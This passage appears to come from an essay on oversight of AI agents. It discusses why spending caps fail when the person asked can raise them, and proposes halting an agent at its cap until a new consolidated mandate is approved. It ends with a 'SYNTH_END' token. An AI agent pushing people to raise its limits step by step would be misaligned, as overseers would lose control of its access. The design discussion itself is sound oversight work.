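A cap also works only if the person asked to raise it can't simply do so. A procurement officer has no power to waive the directive, but a finance manager who chose the cap can usually raise it, and a colleague asked at step 10 would face the same reasons to agree. The company could rule out any increase during a job, so an agent that reached the cap would have to stop and hand over what it had finished. Anyone who wanted the rest done would then have to approve a new mandate that lists all the permissions together. The drawback is that some jobs would stop when finishing them would have been cheaper.
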